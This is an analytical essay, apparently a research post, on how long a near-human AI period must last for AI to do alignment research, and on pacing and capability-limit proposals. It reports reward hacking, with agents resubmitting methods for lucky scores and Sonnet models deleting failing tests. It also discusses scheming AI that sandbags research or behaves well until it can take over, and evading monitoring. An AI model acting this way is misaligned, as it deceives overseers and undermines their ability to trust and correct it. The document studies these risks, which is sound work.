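*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of human review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that an earlier report on the system described three submissions, one of which passed. If each had only a 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 66% of the time, so the papers could have been much worse than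 the workshop's average submission.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and produced five finished papers. AI reviewers gave them favourable or borderline ratings as workshop papers but judged them below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty.

### The same model on alignment problems with a score

Claude Opus 4.8 failed both of the Kirgis trials but did much better at a different kind of research that same summer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The same study includes the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Opus 4.8.

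For each kind of behaviour, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, and each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden to check that the improvements were real, and the leading method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases.

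For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours. The AI's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The AI cost about $4 an hour, and the people cost $150.

The comparison favours the AI because the people submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

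Even so, these results contrast sharply with the Kirgis trials. The same model could search for alignment methods better and more cheaply than experienced people when it had a score to improve, but it couldn't recognize when an open-ended project was going badly. If one general ability determined how well AI does research, we would expect the model's results on the two kinds of task to be closer.

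Human guidance also made less difference than one might expect. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In an earlier Anthropic experiment with nine copies of Opus 4.6, however, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the copies improved much faster when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

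The newer model may need less direction, or the newer problems may have been easier to search. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying many different directions might work as well as having good research taste, if taste means choosing directions that work. This is plausible when each attempt takes half an hour on one chip. When an experiment takes a month on thousands of chips, somebody has to choose well. A model that lacks this skill could therefore still do well on short, small experiments.

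### AI research inside companies and laboratories

Companies' own experience is less controlled than these trials, but it covers much more work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that, according to Google DeepMind in October, AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, even though it wrote most of the company's production code. Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

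AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% took no human time and the 88% took as long as before, programming would be only 1.14 times as fast. The real speedup is probably larger, because AI surely saves time on many of the 88% too.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Newer models may explain the difference. Alternatively, AI may already have been contributing a lot in October while further progress was getting harder at about the same rate.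 Kavukcuoglu's statement is closer to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

OpenAI has given an example of AI doing a larger piece of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol needed only a short prompt to find training settings, select chips and run the later training of another model. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But most of that work is engineering, which the agents in the Kirgis trials also did well.

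People still seem to matter most at the beginning of a project. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct AI agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

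Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, so if the scientists spent all of that time on research, they would do about 1.2 times as much. The time savings are their own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

The survey seems to contradict the Kirgis trials, in which the agents ran experiments easily but had few good ideas. The results probably differ because the experiments were of different kinds. An AI agent can run a machine-learning experiment by itself, but it can't grow cells or treat patients. Even an AI with all of a scientist's intellectual skills would have to wait for those results. So the backlog is good evidence that research speeds up unevenly, but weak evidence about whether the thinking behind it depends on one ability or many.

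### How newer models could change the answer

The evidence from 2026 suggests that research ability arrives as many capabilities, at least for language models. AI became good at engineering and at searching for methods when the results could be scored, but it remained poor at judging its own open-ended work. Some of the scored skills are also improving quickly. *ImportAI 449* reports that scores on PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI can train small language models to do better on a set of questions, rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. On this evidence, pessimists are right that research skills arrive at different times, but they can't assume that AI will be of little use to researchers until the last one arrives.

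A missing general ingredient would produce much the same record until somebody supplied it, though. Kirgis and colleagues list five failures:

- misjudging what counts as publishable research
- responding uncreatively to problems with the design
- not backing out of dead ends
- using time and money badly
- drifting away from instructions

All five could come from one weakness, such as a poor sense of how a long project is going. The trial's collaborators disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or sticking to an early belief.

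AI may already have part of the missing judgement. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis and colleagues trials raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. If these reviews are accurate, developers could use them as a reward to train agents to do research that passes. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The follow-up essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that more targeted training and better software around the models might overcome the current limits, and proposes regular trials to track how fast this happens. It adds that a shortage of computing power or of data from real-world experiments could slow progress even after that.

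The models in these trials were out of date by December 2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, among others, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. If all five failures disappeared in a single generation of models, the case for one general ability would be much stronger. If each failure had a 30% chance of disappearing with a new generation, five failures with separate causes would all disappear together about once in 400 generations, while five with the same cause would do so 30% of the time.

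Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a company could have deliberately trained the model on all five weaknesses. Researchers would have to check whether the model had also improved at parts of research it wasn't trained on. So far the change looks more gradual, for example in METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations.

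## How long a near-human period must last for AI to do the alignment work

A near-human period is useful for alignment bootstrapping only if people and AI can finish the research, check it and apply it to the next model before the period ends. Let *W* be the research needed, in years at the pace of today's human researchers, and let *S* be how many times as fast people and AI do it together. The period must then last longer than

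*W*/*S* + time to check the results + time to apply them to the next model

Nobody knows how large *W* is. *S* is easier to estimate, because it depends on how much of the work AI can do and how quickly.

### Why the slowest step matters most

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the research *k* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old pace. Then

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If AI does 90% of the work 30 times as fast, *S* is about 7.7, and 75 days yield about 1.6 years of research. If it does 99% of the work at the same speed, *S* is about 23, and the same 75 days yield about 4.8 years.

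Making the AI faster hardly helps in the first case, because people need 58 of the 75 days for their tenth of the work. An AI ten times faster raises the yield only from 1.6 years to 2.0. In the second case the AI's work takes 58 of the days, and making it ten times faster raises the yield to about 15 years. The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If they can work at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long the work takes, and the speed-ups rise to 10 in the first case and 30 in the second.

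The table shows how long the research alone would take, with AI working 30 times as fast as people.

| Research needed, at today's human pace | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 2.6 months |
| 20 years | 2.6 years | 10 months |
| 100 years | 13 years | 4.3 years |

Checking the results and training the next model also take time, and a faster researcher doesn't shorten either much. If they take 45 days together, only 30 of the 75 days are left for research, and the yield at 90% falls from 1.6 years to about seven and a half months.

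Bootstrapping also requires this checking time for every generation of AI. In a period of one year with a single new generation, 320 days remain for research, enough for 6.7 years of work at 90%. With four generations, 185 days remain, and with eight, five days remain. Small, rapid steps are safer in one way, because each system is only slightly stronger than the one that checks it, but checking them all can take up the whole period.

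People could save some of this time by checking the AI's work while it continues its research. Carlsmith imagines people evaluating results as they come out and stepping in only when they find a problem. But an error found late spoils everything the AI has built on it.

### Which results people can check

Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), adapted from Leike, for AI that safely does expert-level alignment research. He argues that people should aim for this first, because anyone able to align a superintelligence could also align an expert-level AI researcher, and would then have fast expert help with the rest. He seems right that aligning the researcher is no harder. But people have to spend part of the near-human period making that first system safe, and the plan works only if enough of the period remains for the system to do the research.

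How much work AI can take over depends largely on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a measured quantity improved | Much of the work of making AI more capable |
| Normal science | Experiments, new predictions and mathematical checks | Physics, biology, much of alignment research |
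| Conceptual research | Mainly by thinking about it | Philosophy, forecasting the distant future, some of alignment research |

He is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of judging such work. They have a much weaker record of agreeing about conceptual research. His plan is to have AI first do a huge amount of the research people can check, and to focus that research on finding better ways to judge the rest. For example, AI could test methods for helping people evaluate work they can't follow unaided, or for catching a model that is secretly working against them.

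Carlsmith doubts that average online gig workers could judge new research in string theory, even with AI help. People could instead evaluate the AI that produced the work. They would study whether a model trained to behave well on tasks they can check also behaves well on tasks they can't, and if it does, trust it with conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks such experiments could be very informative as long as the model isn't deliberately misleading the people who run them.

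Capability research has more results that a computer can score than alignment research does, so AI may take over a larger share of it. If AI does 99% of capability research and 90% of alignment research, both at 30 times human speed, capability research goes three times as fast as alignment research. In 75 days, alignment advances by 1.6 years and capabilities by 4.8 years. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating work that is hard to score. But he worries that they may not manage it until late in an intelligence explosion, when little time remains for alignment.

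A scheming AI could also make the period less productive without anyone noticing. Carlsmith warns that it might hold back good research it could do. Suppose it could do its 90% of the work 30 times as fast as people but does it only three times as fast. *S* falls from 7.7 to 2.5, and 75 days yield six months of research instead of 19. People might attribute the slow progress to the difficulty of the problem. Carlsmith considers trying to get good research out of a scheming AI anyway, but he finds this option "quite scary" and thinks it would probably require very reliable ways of checking the work itself.

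Some of the other obstacles are ordinary. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Somebody also has to do the tedious work of setting the AI up for the job, and a company has to divert computing power to it from other uses. Carlsmith considers these obstacles extremely serious, and the only answer he offers is to do the work and make the time. He also points out that AI well short of his milestone could produce evidence that the problem is too hard to solve this way, which might persuade people to stop.

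### Estimates of the period's length

Estimates of how long people will have are hard to compare because they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, in the 2025 dispute | AI is at least very helpful for safety work | Not specified | At least 6 to 12 months |
| The case put to Shlegeris in 2025 | AI is near human level in general | AI is obviously superintelligent | 3 years |
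| Greenblatt's model, ordinary progress | AI is just below the best researchers | AI is about as strong as people could control | About 3 years |
| Greenblatt's model, AI speeding up research | The same | The same | About 7.5 months |

The three years in the second row come from a MIRI researcher's hypothetical question and were not a forecast.

Greenblatt's estimate for the 2025 dispute starts earlier than the others, when AI is very helpful but may still be far from doing most of the work. The starting point matters because progress depends heavily on how much of the research AI does. If AI worked at 30 times human speed, a year would yield 1.9 years of progress with AI doing half the research, 7.7 years at 90%, and 23 years at 99%. A few months at the end of the period could therefore produce more progress than several years at the beginning, if people can still trust and check the AI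 by then.

A contributor to *The Problem* objected that AI had no particular reason to speed up safety research more than capability research, and that the remaining safety work might be no smaller than the work needed to reach superintelligence. If both are true, safety research will not finish first. It finishes first only if

safety work / safety speed-up < capability work / capability speed-up

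With speed-ups of 7.7 and 23, the safety work would have to be less than a third as large as the capability work. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes a near-human period will be enough by itself. People can respond by using their AI researchers mainly for safety or by forbidding some uses of new models in capability research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models takeoff as a series of milestones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses two of them. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and so can automate all of it. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. In the period between them, AI could do a researcher's whole job but might still need people for other work. This period leaves out the earlier time when AI does most of the research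 with human help, and any time between the second milestone and vastly superhuman AI.

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Since he already counts that help, his "many years" refers to the length of the period, not to *W*. None of the lengths in the table comes close to many years.

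### Whether methods tested on weak AI will work on strong AI

Even a long period might not help if the methods people develop during it stop working when it ends. Yudkowsky made this objection in the 2025 dispute over *The Problem*. He compared AI to a dragon people raise in a city. While it is small, they can learn how to handle it and survive their mistakes. Once it is strong enough to burn the city, what they have learned has to work the first time. The problem is the same whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred.

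Shlegeris accepted that no plan could remove all the risk in that step. But Yudkowsky claimed that the methods would probably fail, and Shlegeris thought this didn't follow just because the two situations differ. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. To show that a safety method will fail, someone has to explain which change will break it.

Another participant framed the question as how closely a test matches the real thing. Crash tests are good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the ones tested. Engineers can test a satellite's parts in a vacuum chamber, but gravity still acts on them there, and the radiation in space is different.

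Yudkowsky imagined two dozen changes, such as the AI becoming smarter than any person and later smarter than humanity, being written by earlier AIs, and having options it never had during training. People would see early signs of 12 and foresee another six, leaving six that nobody has prepared for. If each of those has an independent 10% chance of defeating the safety methods, the methods survive 53% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, they survive less than 2% of the time. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagree mostly about these chances, which can't be determined by counting the changes.

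Shlegeris worried most about the change in the AI's chance of success, since a scheming AI has reason to behave well until it can win. But he saw no reason why an AI should become able to scheme only when it became able to take over. If schemers appear earlier, people can learn to detect and prevent scheming while failure is still survivable. Shlegeris thought that if people refined their methods over a long period of slow progress, up to AI that could basically replace AI researchers, and the methods had worked well until then, they would be fairly likely to work for one more tenfold increase in effective compute.

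A slow crossing helps with this by giving people time to take small steps, which the dragon comparison leaves out. On Greenblatt's figures, effective compute ordinarily grows tenfold in about ten months, but it would do so every two months in the first year after AI takes over a company's AI research. If it takes 45 days to check a new model and apply the results to the next one, people could do this before each tenfold increase, but in the accelerated year they would have only about two weeks left for research each time.

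Yudkowsky also doubted that people would use the time well. He pointed out that the methods were already failing, since Anthropic's Sonnet models were deleting tests that their code had failed instead of fixing the code, and nobody had halted development. Shlegeris replied that he was discussing what gradual progress would make possible, and had not predicted what companies would do. He was right to separate the two questions, but a plan works only if gradual progress makes the alignment work possible and companies then do it. Yudkowsky allowed that if the optimists were right about the science and lacked only a couple of years, people might be able to gain those years through something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown, but he expected the methods to fail with or without the extra time.

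### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

The length of a near-human period depends partly on companies and governments, since companies can choose how soon to use each new model for capability research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

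The limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models during this period, but could still use it for safety research. The proposal therefore partly addresses the contributor's objection to *The Problem*, because for a while the strongest AI would speed up safety research without also speeding up work on future frontier models. The 75 days in the earlier example is the midpoint of Amodei's range.

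A 75-day wait delays progress by less than 75 days per model, because capability research can continue with older models. Lifland's group estimated the effect with its takeoff model. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
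|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The figures are medians, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. Subtracting one column from the other gives a rough estimate of how much longer the stretch between the two milestones would last, which is six weeks to three months for the longer wait. If AI did 90% of the alignment research at 30 times human speed, that would add one to two years of work. At 99%, it would add three to six years.

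Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After Amodei's second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate. He optimistically supposes that AI will need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits total 12 weeks, and the delay in Lifland's model is much shorter than that.

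Anthropic also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland says the delay lasted six weeks and applied only to pretraining, while research continued. Using his model, he estimates that it delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. A company can evidently sacrifice weeks of pretraining without gaining much time if its researchers keep improving the method that the delayed run will use.

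Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts this last point instead of arguing for it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks people need. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as the race with China allowed.

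Lifland's objection about China is strong if alignment needs many years, since no American law alone could provide that much time. If five years of research would be enough and AI could do 99% of it, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would nearly cover the research. The proposal depends on an estimate of *W* that neither side can support with much evidence.

### Limiting how capable AI becomes

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence can become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The length of the period would then depend on how quickly safety research progressed. If the research took ten years and everyone followed the rule, AI would stay below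 the next threshold for ten years.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, thinks the proposal amounts to saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies agree on real thresholds, but it is a fair description of what they have agreed on so far.

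OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss that language models minimize when they learn to predict text. If the average loss in natural logarithms is *L*, perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

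OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as the measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit based on perplexity would account for that improvement, which a cap on chips would miss.

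Models could also reach a perplexity limit quickly. Based on the rates Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's models, a loss limit 0.1 below the current level would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old pace, but would take less than eight months at the pace since early 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives the details.

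The first drawback is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they get 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability score. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Companies could also avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same.

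Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make the safety problem harder while giving people more time to solve it.

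Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much time a limit on pretraining perplexity might gain. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, overall capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Greenblatt's accelerated period of seven and a half months would then last about 14 months (10 to 21 across the interval). Ivanov is unsure whether his result carries over, especially if companies can progress only through later training and put all their effort into it.

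Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are more relevant to a near-human period, because they bear on whether people can still check the AI's work and for how much longer. Neither is as simple to measure as perplexity, though, and a company could have reasons to understate both.

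Companies might also use the time gained by a limit to find better training methods, a problem that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, draws from Kaplan's post. Christiano's 2021 warning about unused ability building up applies here too. A company that found a way during the wait to get ten times as much out of its computers could use it as soon as the wait ended. On Greenblatt's figures, that would be worth ten months of ordinary progress, several times as long as the wait Amodei proposes.
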